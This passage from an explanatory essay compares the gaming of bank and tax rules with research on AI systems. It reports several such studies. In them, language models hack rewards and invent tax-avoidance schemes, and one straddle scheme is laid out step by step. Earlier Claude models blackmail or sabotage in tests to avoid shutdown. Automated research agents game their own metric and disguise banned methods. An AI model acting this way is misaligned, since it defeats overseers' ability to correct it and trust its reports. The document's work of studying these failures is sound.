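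The Federal Reserve (2023) published a post-mortem seven weeks later, written by staff who had not directly supervised the bank. It blamed the bank's managers first but also severely criticized the Federal Reserve. Supervisors had 31 unresolved complaints against the bank, about three times as many as at similar banks, yet rated its capital and liquidity as satisfactory. They spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required improvements, and the bank failed before they delivered it. Partly because of the pandemic, scheduled supervision hours had fallen by over 40% between 2017 and 2020, while the bank was growing fast. Supervisory staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting.

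The rules had also changed. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which the strictest standards automatically applied from $50 billion of assets to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve could still apply them to banks above $100 billion, but in 2019 it chose a lighter version for most of these. Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive had asked Congress for a higher threshold in 2015. The Federal Reserve later estimated how the bank would have done under the old rules:

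| Old requirement | Estimated result for Silicon Valley Bank |
|---|---|
| Full liquidity coverage ratio of 100% | Failed, with 91% in December 2022 and 83% in February 2023 |
| Net stable funding ratio | Passed |
| Leverage ratio of 3% | Passed |
| Counting losses on bonds it might sell | Capital ratio of 10.4% instead of 12.1%, still above the basic 7% |
| Yearly stress test by supervisors | First test in 2020 instead of 2024; result unknown |

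The failed liquidity test is the best evidence that the loosening mattered, but the bank would still have run out of money if it had passed, unless passing had made it change its business or had kept depositors calm. To pass in February 2023, it would have needed about $14 billion more in liquid assets. That shortfall implies that the test allowed for net withdrawals of roughly $80 billion over 30 days, while customers were on course to take out $140 billion in two days.

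A stress test might not have helped either, because the Federal Reserve's main scenarios in those years assumed that interest rates would fall. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* presents the argument that the ordinary standards for all banks were more likely to catch these problems than the rules Congress had loosened. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* objects that the post-mortem blamed the 2018 reform instead of inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises. Higher rates were the immediate cause of the losses, but most banks survived them. The loosening probably made the failure more likely, but weak supervision of a badly run bank probably mattered more.

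### How much of it was gaming

What happened was mostly ordinary bad management. The bonds were safe from default, and the losses were visible in the published accounts rather than hidden by a legal structure. The clearest gaming involved the bank's own measure of interest rate risk, which depended partly on how long its bonds would last compared with its deposits. The bank had breached its limit on this risk on and off since 2017. The Federal Reserve found that in April 2022 managers changed the assumption about how long deposits would stay, which dealt with the breach on paper without changing the bonds or the depositors. The bank also removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates, because it was focused on short-term profit.

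Something similar happened with liquidity. From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed a stress test it was required to run on itself. Its managers arranged some extra funding, but too slowly, and they also switched to less conservative assumptions in the test. Changing the assumptions was very close to reward hacking, and it took little ingenuity because the bank wrote the test itself.

The old rules might have led to a more familiar kind of gaming, in which a bank stays below a threshold to escape a rule. Under those rules, Silicon Valley Bank would have faced the full liquidity rule only because it had more than $10 billion of foreign exposure. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that the bank might have kept its exposure or its size below the old thresholds.

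### Whether reform erodes

In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), the law professor John Coffee offers a theory that accounts for the 2018 loosening without relying on loopholes. He argues that investors and the public are numerous but badly organised, whereas banks are few, rich and well organised. A crisis makes people angry enough to overcome this disadvantage, and politicians pass strong laws. The anger then fades, and the banks win back ground through weak implementation, mild enforcement and eventually new legislation. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

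*The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) applied the theory to the first decade after the crash. The best example is bankers' pay. Dodd-Frank told regulators to restrain bonuses that encouraged dangerous risks, and they proposed making senior executives at the largest banks wait up to four years for 60% of their incentive pay. They drafted rules in 2011 and again in 2016 but adopted neither. Most of that failure came before Donald Trump took office, so a change of president can't explain it. Banks also avoided new rules on derivatives by trading through foreign subsidiaries that the American parent didn't guarantee. Coffee thought the reforms had weakened much faster than those of the 1930s, which lasted about half a century.

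Events since then mostly fit this pattern. In July 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank failed, American regulators proposed final Basel III rules that would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 16%. Banks campaigned against the proposal, including with television advertisements. In September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision outlined a much smaller increase, but regulators had adopted nothing by the time the administration changed in January 2025. This outcome fits Coffee's account slightly less well, since he expects reform to be easiest just after a crisis. Reform probably stalled because the government protected every depositor and charged the cost to other banks, so few voters lost anything. Overseers may therefore learn less from failures they handle well.

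In November 2025 regulators loosened the leverage ratio for the largest banks, effective April 2026. The new rule cuts required capital by less than 2% at the parent companies, but by more than a quarter, or over $200 billion, at their insured banks. Most of that money has to stay within the group. There was also a reasonable case for the change, because a leverage ratio requires as much capital for a government bond as for a risky loan. A bank constrained by it therefore has a reason to replace government bonds with risky loans, just as banks moved into riskier assets within the categories of Basel I.

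Other changes are harder to defend as fine-tuning. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its stress test models and asking for comments on its scenarios before using them. A bank that knows the model can choose assets whose risks the model underestimates, though banks, which had sued for more openness, have a fair complaint about secret rules that determine their capital. The Federal Reserve also planned to cut the staff of its supervision division in Washington by about 30% by the end of 2026, three years after its own review linked slow supervision to a bank failure. In December 2025 two other regulators withdrew guidance from 2013 that had discouraged banks from lending to heavily indebted companies, arguing partly that it had pushed this lending to non-banks.

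Europe was Coffee's main exception. He suggested that lobbyists find it harder to win over a continent with no single ruling party, but also that Europe might be later in the cycle. The second explanation now looks more plausible. Britain abolished its cap on bankers' bonuses in 2023. Britain and the European Union postponed parts of Basel III to 2027, largely because they didn't want their banks to face stricter rules than American banks do. In December 2025 the Bank of England lowered its estimate of how much capital British banks need, from 14% of risk-weighted assets to 13%. Barnard was right that competition between countries did not stop them from adopting stress tests, but it has slowed the completion of the capital rules.

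Loosening can be a correction rather than erosion, because laws written in anger can go too far. Coffee himself thinks that the original $50 billion threshold was probably too low and that $250 billion may be too high. Loosening may also have causes other than lobbying. In *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation*, James (2022) compares American banking with asset management between 2008 and 2018 and argues that strictness depended on what regulators believed regulation was for and on concerns about reputation. That could help explain why strictness varied between the two industries, which a general account of fading public anger does not.

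So far the repairs have eroded only partly. Large banks still have more than twice the capital ratio they had in early 2009, and the stress tests and liquidity rules remain in force. But Congress cut back the stricter rules for mid-sized banks after eight years, and one of the banks they would have covered failed five years later. In the earlier model, a closed scheme returned only if somebody redesigned it. Here Congress itself loosened the rules, and regulators can't prevent that by getting better at closing loopholes.

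Coffee's remedy is a permanent watchdog, funded by the industry, with members who would choose their own successors. It would comment publicly on any weakening of the rules and might be able to delay it for up to a year, but Congress could still abolish the watchdog.

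## Experiments in which AI systems find loopholes and others patch them

Researchers can write rules into a simulation, train an AI system to score well under them and patch each loophole it finds. They can then rerun the simulation under different rules, which nobody can do with the 2008 crisis. They also know what the system read and when each patch was added, while historians of tax avoidance rarely have comparable details. The disadvantage is that the researchers also have to invent the world that determines whether a scheme works.

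### Real rules with their patches removed

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated rule systems. They based 32 on real rules whose loopholes people had exploited and rule-makers had later tried to close, such as those on insider share sales, bankruptcy, drug patents and airline tickets. They removed the historical patches and kept them as an answer key. They based another 20 on invented institutions with planted loopholes, and made the last 20 by moving those institutions into fantasy worlds, where knowledge of real regulation would help less.

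They then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open model, separately on each rule system. Each round of training went as follows:

1. The model reads the rules, the patches added so far and a list of what earns or loses points. It never sees the answer key or how the simulation works.
2. It writes six plans in ordinary prose.
3. A second language model translates each plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their consequences and adds up the points.
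4. A plan that breaks a patch earns no reward. The others earn more the higher they rank among the six, with a bonus for beating the best earlier score.
5. Training adjusts the model to make plans like the better-rewarded ones more likely.
6. The system writes a patch against each successful exploit and adds it to the rules for the next round.

Ten rounds produced 60 plans for each rule system. Nothing in the instructions asked the model to look for loopholes.

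In the airline example, the traveller earns one point for every dollar saved and 50 for arriving. Suppose a flight from A to B costs $400, but a flight from A to C with a change at B costs $250. A traveller who wants to reach B can buy the cheaper ticket and leave the airport there. The trained model proposed this trick and advised carrying only hand luggage, since checked bags would go on to C, and not linking frequent-flyer accounts to such bookings. The plan matched nine of the ten patches in the answer key.

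Across the 32 real rule systems, the trained model found loopholes corresponding to 61.25% of the historical patches. Of the strategies it found, 90.85% matched a historical patch. Liu and colleagues compared this with three ways of searching that used the same number of plans but no training:

| Method | Historical patches matched | Strategies that matched a historical patch | Planted loopholes matched in fantasy worlds |
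|---|---|---|---|
| Training, with a patch after each exploit | 61.25% | 90.85% | 52.10% |
| 60 plans at once, without new patches | 53.75% | 84.34% | 60.60% |
| Repeated attempts, with new patches | 42.81% | 79.32% | 50.92% |
| Combining and altering the best plans | 53.44% | 78.73% | 59.49% |

Training therefore added only 7.5 percentage points to what the same model achieved by writing 60 plans at once. In the fantasy worlds, training did worse than that simple method. The model already had most of its ability to find these loopholes before it was rewarded for using them.

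Some of that ability may come from memory, since the historical loopholes are public and the model had probably read about many of them. In the drug patent rules, its exploits led first to a patch resembling a 2003 American law, then to limits resembling a 2013 Supreme Court decision, and then to reforms that Congress has debated but not passed. A model that had read about drug patents might produce the same sequence. Still, the model in the experiment found about half of the loopholes planted in invented worlds. A version trained only on the real rules did even better on the invented ones, at its best beating a version trained directly on them by more than 15 points, so training seems to teach some general skill.

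A language model also decided which strategies matched which patches. Human annotators agreed with it on 93 of 100 sampled pairs, but two humans working independently agreed with each other on only 83, so the percentages are approximate even though they are reported with decimals.

### A hundred rounds of patching

Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 on five of the real rule systems:

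| Rules | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Training step with the best score | Plans that passed in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |

On average, the best scores levelled off early, although in government purchasing they peaked halfway through. The number of loopholes kept growing throughout the 100 rounds.

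These two results are compatible if high-value loopholes are rarer than low-value ones. Suppose a rule system has three loopholes worth 100, 60 and 30 points, and hundreds worth 5 points or less. Once the overseer has closed the three large ones, the gamer can keep finding new loopholes, but none will be worth more than 5 points. In the earlier formula, L = a × T × v, the launch rate *a* stays high while the value *v* of each scheme falls, so the loss *L* can stay low even though gaming never stops.

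However, the simulation was unusually favourable to the overseer. Its actions and their consequences were fixed, so nobody could invent a new financial product that opened another loophole worth 100 points. The patch for a successful exploit arrived before the next round, whereas the American and British tax schemes described earlier ran for roughly 8 to 18 years. A plan that violated a patch earned nothing, there was no appeal, and no promoter had already collected a fee. The levelling off shows that fast patching can limit the gains from gaming a fixed system, but real tax and banking systems keep changing.

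Even under these conditions, many patches banned the visible way of earning points but left the underlying mechanism alone. In the drug patent and credit card rules, later plans kept the old exploit and reworded it to fit the patches. The low scores may understate the harm from such plans, because points measure the gamer's gain, not how much of the rule's purpose survives.

Each 0% pass rate describes a single round, so the patches may or may not have blocked every loophole. A rulebook with 58 extra restrictions may also block honest plans. The experiment did not measure how often this happened, although it could be a serious problem for a real drug company or airline passenger.

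### Heavier penalties and self-criticism

An overseer that can't close every loophole might try increasing the penalties for failure. Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the scoring rules by factors from 0 to 20. In the social media rules, for example, the penalty for a suspended account is normally 100 points, so it would be 2,000 at the highest setting. Heavier penalties delayed the first successful exploit, but the model still rediscovered most of the historical loopholes.

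The penalties applied to bad outcomes, not to the use of a loophole, so multiplying them by 20 doesn't affect a plan that never gets the account suspended. The test shows that larger fines do little against schemes designed to avoid triggering them. It didn't cover an overseer that could recognise a loophole and fine its use directly.

Changes to the training method also had modest effects. Without any defence, the model recovered 70% of the historical patches on three sets of high-stakes rules. The best defence, which made the model's plans less varied, reduced the share to 57%.

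When Liu and colleagues asked the model to criticise its own plans, it flagged only 37% of its loopholes as exploitative. It did better when a plan openly mentioned law or ethics, and worse when the exploit depended on an ambiguous procedure or on two rules interacting. It often refused a direct request to hack the system but almost never refused when asked to earn a high score, even though the resulting plans exploited the same rules.

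Liu and colleagues describe their results as evidence of a mechanism, not an estimate of economic damage. The answer key includes only loopholes that somebody eventually noticed, and a simulation leaves out much of how real institutions respond. Four other open models recovered 46% to 52% of the historical patches, so the behaviour isn't limited to one model. However, the experiment did not include the strongest commercial models or agents that can use tools, and it did not test defences such as expert review or monitoring after a rule takes effect.

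### A planner and an auditor that adapt to each other

In the simulation just described, only the gamer learned. Bhattacharya (2025) let both sides adapt in an MIT master's thesis, *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms*. One language model acted as a tax planner and proposed transactions that would reduce both tax and suspicion, while another acted as an auditor and wrote patterns for detecting avoidance.

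The thesis studied a known American tax scheme called iBOB, short for Installment Bogus Optional Basis. Its users pass an asset through linked partnerships to raise its recorded cost, so that a later sale shows little or no taxable gain. The planner repeatedly rediscovered iBOB and found variants more effective than the known ones. The auditor responded with patterns that targeted the schemes more closely, the planner changed its transactions, and the cycle of avoidance and enforcement repeated.

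This oscillation resembles Kane's regulatory dialectic, in which each settlement prompts new avoidance. But an oscillation can be harmless or ruinous, depending on how high losses rise. Gaming is bounded if losses stay between, say, 1% and 3% of the tax due, but not if each peak is higher than the last. The auditor here could also write a new pattern as soon as the planner changed tactics, without waiting for a budget or a court. The thesis is therefore better evidence that gaming and patching continue than that losses stay within safe limits.

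### A tax strategy invented by a language model

The simulations all simplify the law, but *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) uses the text of actual American statutes, regulations and court decisions. Its 36 known tax strategies come mostly from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions. A tax expert needed at least nine hours to reconstruct and verify each one, because the details are deliberately left out of public descriptions.

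For each strategy, the team gave a model the relevant law, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and asked it to work out the steps. They tested OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. An expert judged that 11 of o1-preview's 36 answers and 7 of Claude's worked under the law provided. Most of o1-preview's failed answers could not have worked even with major changes.

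One of the successful answers appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund, which pools several people's money, and a straddle, a pair of financial bets in which one gains whatever the other loses. Suppose a taxpayer owns 90% of the fund and the two bets have moved by $1 million each:

1. The fund closes the losing bet and passes $900,000 of the loss to the taxpayer.
2. The other participants put in more money, which reduces the taxpayer's share to 10%.
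3. Later in the same tax year, the fund closes the winning bet and passes only $100,000 of the gain to the taxpayer.

The fund has broken even, but the taxpayer reports a net loss of $800,000. Using that loss to offset other gains taxed at 20% saves $160,000. The other participants report the matching gain, so the arrangement works best if they pay little tax. Closing both bets in the same tax year avoids a rule that Congress wrote to stop people from using straddles to create artificial losses.

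The strategy was more impressive as reasoning than as a threat to the Treasury. In *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025), the same three researchers wrote that it would probably lose in court and that users would likely have to report it to the IRS. They still called it a wake-up call about the risk to tax revenue. A probable defeat in court is limited comfort because promoters can sell a scheme for years before the courts reject it, as happened with the British loan schemes.

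The team also tested newer models, but on different tasks. OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, could supply a missing step in a known strategy only about half the time. When the researchers altered each of the 36 strategies so that it definitely failed, these models still judged between 12 and 20 of them to be at least legally arguable, which made them unreliable checkers of other models' ideas.

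These models are now well behind the best available, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the invention test with current ones. The nearest recent evidence is a benchmark of ordinary tax work from Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. The best 2026 models scored between 71% and 88% depending on the type of task, with Claude Fable 5.1 leading in four categories and GLM 5.3 in two. A model that can find the right legal authority and calculate the tax has some of the skills needed to design a scheme, but the benchmark doesn't test whether it can invent one. The 2024 success rate is probably best treated as a minimum for today's models.

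### Searching for loopholes before a law takes effect

A tax authority can use the same methods. Liu and colleagues suggest training a model against a draft rule to expose its gaps before anyone can exploit them. A draft is much easier to change than a law that thousands of people already use. In two of the three tax histories, most of the delay came after officials had recognised the problem.

In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) translated selected tax and company laws into formal rules and built a prototype that explored many ways for an American technology company to set up subsidiaries abroad. In every complete structure, the group sold the same product in the same four countries, so its profit after tax should have been about the same. Instead, profits fell into clusters with sharp jumps between them.

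The program then checked which laws the most profitable structures used unusually often. Two Dutch provisions stood out, both concerning dealings with low-tax places such as Bermuda. They are part of the "Dutch sandwich", a scheme that multinationals often combined with the Double Irish. This is useful for finding a suspicious law without knowing the scheme in advance, but the researchers knew the scheme and chose the laws accordingly, so they haven't shown that the prototype would have warned anyone in 2000.

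Formal logic can also make checking easier. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) used a language model to help translate American tax law into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, so that a program could test the rules for contradictions. GPT-4o alone detected an inconsistency in the law with only one of three prompting methods. The program gives the same answer every time, but that answer can be wrong if the translation is wrong.

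Whether early searching favours the overseer depends on the other side's model and budget. Suppose a draft law contains ten loopholes and the government's model finds six, which are closed before the law passes. Promoters using the same model will mostly find the same six, but those with a better model, or more money to run it, may find the other four.

The government also has to check what its model finds, whereas promoters can stop as soon as they have one scheme worth selling. Each of the 36 known strategies took an expert at least nine hours. At that rate, 1,000 candidates would take one lawyer about five years.

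Publishing a list of loopholes creates another problem, because people can use it to exploit the loopholes as well as to close them. Blair-Stanek and colleagues shared all 36 strategies with IRS researchers but released only five to the public.

### Tax audits for a model in training

The experiments above concern rules written for people and companies, but AI developers face the same contest when they train a model. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies this contest using ideas from the economics of tax enforcement. The researchers trained small models to score well with a reward model, a second AI system that rates answers as a substitute for human judgement. Two stronger reward models gave a better measure of quality, but the small models normally received no scores from them during training.

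Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in score had no matching gain in quality. The models learned different behaviours depending on what each reward model scored highly. One gave higher scores to confident detail, and models trained on it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws, towns and other things in 97% to 100% of tests. Another gave higher scores to signs of diligence, and models trained on it left 67% to 98% of simple factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

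Quality levelled off but did not collapse. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a standard penalty that keeps a model close to its starting behaviour. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, quality fell further from its peak. The bounded result therefore seems to depend at least partly on limiting how far the model can optimize.

They also tried audits. In a random share of cases, the better quality measure replaced the ordinary score, and the model paid a fine if the ordinary score had been much too generous. The expected fine was the same in each version of the random audit, so a simple theory of deterrence would predict the same effect:

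| Audit policy | Size of fine | How often judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | None | 66.6% |
| 2% of answers, at random | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% of answers, at random | 5 | 71.4% |
| Suspicious answers only | 20 | 73.1% |

Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. Part of the reason is specific to AI training, where a rare but enormous fine lets a few examples dominate each update. Targeted audits worked best, but the share of answers audited grew from a planned 5% to 8.2% as the model changed. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the level of suspicion that triggered an audit, similar to the way taxpayers cluster near a threshold, but the excess was too small to distinguish clearly from chance.

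### Patching the behaviour of an AI system

Developers can also patch bad behavior after training has produced it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tried to do this. In fictional tests, earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime to protect a goal or avoid being shut down.

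The obvious patch was to train on similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well. About 10,000 such examples cut Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits of other situations. Such a patch can make oversight worse, because the test no longer detects a problem that remains in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

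Training on another set of examples generalised better. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice, so the AI itself has no incentive to misbehave. Matching the resulting improvement in the test score had taken 28 times as much test-like data, and the new examples also produced a better result on a broader audit. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal, as misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's statement of its values.

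Teaching reasons is somewhat like relying on a broad standard instead of a list of banned transactions. But Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that it would stop a model from learning to reward hack in training that rewards hacking. Similarly, a taxpayer who understands why a tax exists may still avoid it to save money.

### AI researchers that write the patches

If AI speeds up the search for loopholes, it might speed up patching too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. The agents had up to 48 hours per failure to read the literature, propose and test training methods, and share their results.

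The researchers designed the score to discourage narrow fixes. Each failure had three to five tests, and a method's score was the geometric mean of the improvements on them. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third, its score was zero, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 53%. A separate test, which the agents never saw, checked whether the improvement carried over.

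For all ten failures, the agents' leading method improved results on the hidden test. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Methods developed against only one test did not generalize. This resembles Kutasov and colleagues' result and the difference between narrow and broad reporting of offshore accounts.

The agents' best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers on the seven failures the researchers had made proposals for. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%, according to Anthropic. The comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts at each failure, while the researchers submitted ideas without seeing any results. It still shows that an overseer with AI assistance can try far more patches than one without.

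The agents also gamed their own measure. A monitoring system flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping random variation would improve its score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others copied the format of the tests or disguised a banned method to get it past the reviewer. Chen and colleagues excluded the cheating they detected, and none of the methods they reported came from it, but they note that these agents were not trying hard to escape detection.

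The method also requires somebody to define and measure the failure first. Tax officials can't patch a scheme they haven't noticed, and an AI researcher has nothing to improve if no test exists for a new kind of misbehaviour. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automating this research could persuade people that a dangerously misaligned system is safe, even if none of the AI researchers deliberately sabotages it. Chen and colleagues chose failures with established tests partly to avoid that danger, so their success provides little evidence about failures that people can't yet measure.

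## Whether the record carries over to stronger optimizers

Someone who finds the histories of tax and banking reassuring about AI might reason as follows:

1. People have gamed tax and banking rules for generations, and the damage has stayed tolerable.
2. It stayed tolerable because certain conditions held.
3. The same conditions will hold when AI systems do the gaming.
4. The damage from AI systems will therefore stay tolerable too.

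The first premise is roughly true of rich countries, provided that "tolerable" means governments could repair the damage afterwards. The histories suggest six conditions that could fill in the second:

- Losses came in amounts that governments could repair.
- Schemes eventually became visible.
- Overseers could close schemes about as fast as new ones appeared.
- Overseers could hire people about as able as the gamers.
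- Gamers feared punishment.
- Gamers needed the system to survive. A tax avoider wants courts that protect property, and a bank wants a working currency.

If some of these conditions fail for AI, the conclusion loses its support but could still be true. For example, an overseer that can close a loophole within a day may not need anybody to fear punishment. A more worrying possibility is that the conditions fail together, as the checks on banks did in 2008, because a more capable gamer puts pressure on nearly all of them. Nobody has settled how far AI systems will exceed their overseers in ability, and many disagreements about the conditions are really about that.

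### Overseers as able as the gamers

Tax authorities pay less than accounting firms, and promoters often had better lawyers, but the two sides were never far apart in ability. An IRS lawyer could see what was wrong with the Son of BOSS tax shelter once somebody explained it. The same lawyer might not find the flaw in a scheme from a system much more capable than any human adviser, even with an explanation.

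The economist Robin Hanson doubts that ability matters so much. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) responds to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who feared that society would gradually hand control to systems pursuing goals that are easy to measure. Economists, who have studied delegation for decades, call the person who delegates a task the principal and the person who does it the agent. An agent can earn extra, known as agency rents, when the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does.

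Hanson expects such losses to grow roughly in proportion to the activity. Suppose an agent produces 100 units of value and the principal loses 20 of them through imperfect control, keeping 80. If a more capable agent produces 200, the principal might lose 40 and keep 160. The principal would end up worse off than before only if the loss rose more than sixfold while output doubled. Hanson knew of no support for that in the economics of agency. Economists have found that delegation gets harder when agents can hide more, when results are noisier, or when agents can coordinate more easily, but not that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Their usual models already assume perfectly rational agents and typically predict modest losses.

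This is a good argument against the idea that ability alone makes an agent dangerous. But the usual models assume that the principal reasons perfectly and knows everything the agent could do. In tax terms, the authority already knows every possible scheme and is unsure only about who is using which. Very few models include an agent who reasons better than the principal. Most also assume that a court will enforce the contract. Agency rents don't include harm the agent does later with the money or influence it has gained.

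Economists could add a harmful action to the model that the principal doesn't know about. The model would then predict harm, but only because they had put that action in. It wouldn't show whether real AI systems will have such actions available.

Hanson objects to this kind of reply because every body of theory leaves some combinations of assumptions unexplored, and a critic can always suggest that the problem lies in one of them. He puts the burden of argument on people who say that AI is radically different from the cases economists have studied. That is a fair reply to someone predicting catastrophe, but an optimist who applies the tax record to AI is also making a prediction, and models that leave out the difference in ability can't support it.

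Both sides have illustrated the point with a child who employs adults. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to manage the kingdom, and doubts that the child would be worse off with more capable ones. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, uses an example from the researcher Ajeya Cotra in which an eight-year-old has inherited a $1 trillion company and must hire a chief executive without references or a trusted adult to ask. Some applicants want to help, some want to please the child in the short run, and some want the money. The child must design an interview to tell them apart.

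The stories end differently largely because a young monarch usually has relatives, rival ministers and judges who are as clever as the person managing the treasury and would notice if the money disappeared, while the eight-year-old has nobody like that. For AI, much depends on whether overseers can find help that is both capable enough and independent.

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), propose that AI can provide the help. They distinguish systems with short-term goals, which do jobs that people can judge when they are finished, such as designing a bridge or writing a program, from systems with long-term goals, which pursue a strategy over years. They argue that a rogue system with long-term goals would face people equipped with many short-term systems, which could monitor other AIs and protect computers against attack.

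They give two main reasons for expecting the people to keep up. First, the world is unpredictable enough that extra intelligence helps less and less as plans get longer. They cite army test scores of Swedish men, in which the chief executives of large companies averaged 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, lower than the doctors' average of 1.2. This is weak evidence, because executives also succeed through experience and contacts, and the scores don't measure abilities far beyond the human range. Second, checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. For example, undergraduates can now learn quantum mechanics, which took physicists centuries to discover.

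The second reason is better, although checking isn't always easy. In the tax experiments, models from 2025 often accepted strategies that researchers had deliberately broken. The AI agents that Chen and colleagues tested did open-ended research, so developers have already moved somewhat beyond the short, easily judged tasks that Barak and Edelman had in mind.

A more basic objection to the proposal is that the monitors may share the fault they are supposed to detect. If unwanted aims come from the way developers train AI systems, and developers train the monitors in the same way, the overseer is like a tax authority that recruits all its inspectors from one promoter. Five monitors built on the same model may protect little better than one. Overseers can reduce the danger by mixing systems from different developers, including simpler ones, and by having people check a sample of the work. This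 should help, but most developers use similar data and methods, and nobody knows how many faults their systems share.

This condition therefore holds only partly today. The best AI systems already outperform the available specialists in some technical fields, though people can still check much of the work given enough time. For much stronger systems, the condition holds only if Barak and Edelman are right about AI helpers.

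### Whether failures come to light

Tax schemes leave evidence. Revenue goes missing, promoters advertise, and customers with large bills complain to newspapers. HMRC usually found out about the schemes, though often late.

The AI researcher John Wentworth considers what happens without such evidence in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Engineers normally build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth thinks that humanity will probably survive advanced AI if this process works for AI too, so the dangerous cases are those in which it fails. In one of his examples, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, and the developers stop the program from reporting errors. Customers have as much trouble as before, but the executive no longer hears about it.

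Wentworth fears that a common training method has the same effect. Developers often ask people to rate a model's behaviour and then train the model to earn higher ratings. This fixes some of the problems the raters notice, but it also rewards behaviour with problems they miss. The remaining faults are then harder to see, even if the model is not very capable and isn't trying to hide anything.

An overseer can also fail by not knowing what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works as promised, and nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol, a real case, made engines run more smoothly, but its harm to people's health became clear only after decades of widespread use. Hiring experts only partly solves this problem, because someone who knows little about a subject has trouble telling good experts from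 bad ones.

Wentworth anticipates the objection that companies reward people for hiding problems all the time, and humanity is still here. He replies that large organisations do hide problems, and that the public often learns of them only after a disaster. He argues that humanity survived because it is hard to destroy with only twentieth-century human abilities. If he is right, gaming stayed tolerable because the gamers were too weak to do worse, and the six conditions mattered less than they appear to. The second premise of the optimist's argument would then be wrong.

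The tax record offers only a limited test of this. Large British companies have a much smaller tax gap than small ones, so within the human range, more capable taxpayers don't necessarily cause larger measured losses. But HMRC watches large companies far more closely, and no taxpayer in the figures is much more capable than a good lawyer.

Karnofsky worries about a related problem, which he names after the cyclist Lance Armstrong. Armstrong won seven consecutive Tours de France while officials were catching many of his rivals for doping, and the full story came out more than five years after his last win. Similarly, if a developer changes its training method and then finds fewer cases of deception, the model may have become more honest, it may have become better at deceiving, or it may now be honest only where it would otherwise get caught. The third outcome could still be useful if audits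 were common. Armstrong's case doesn't fit a pessimistic view perfectly, because investigators did eventually catch him, though only after the races were over.

Karnofsky's other comparison is with King Lear, whose daughters flattered him until he gave them the kingdom. Developers can observe how an AI system behaves while people can still correct it or switch it off. They can't cleanly test how the system would behave once people had lost that power, because people still have it during any test.

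Failures in present AI systems do often come to light. OpenAI's 2026 disclosures describe misbehaviour by its own AI agents that people found after the event and then addressed. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses some of these disclosures. But as with tax schemes, a list of discovered failures can't show how many remain undiscovered.

People disagree more about stronger systems. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth, imagines a very careful project that starts with an AI of roughly human ability. The project trains the AI to accept correction, keeps it under strict security and employs many specialists to study its internal workings. The essay tentatively gives a 25% chance that a sudden jump in ability ruins the project, a 50% chance that deception does, and a 70% chance that confusion about the goal does. That leaves about an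 11% chance of avoiding all three (0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3).

These figures are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the three dangers are independent. If the dangers tended to affect the same projects, the chance of success could be as high as 30%. Either way, the essay describes the plan as reckless and likely to fail, and disputes only Wentworth's certainty that it can't work.

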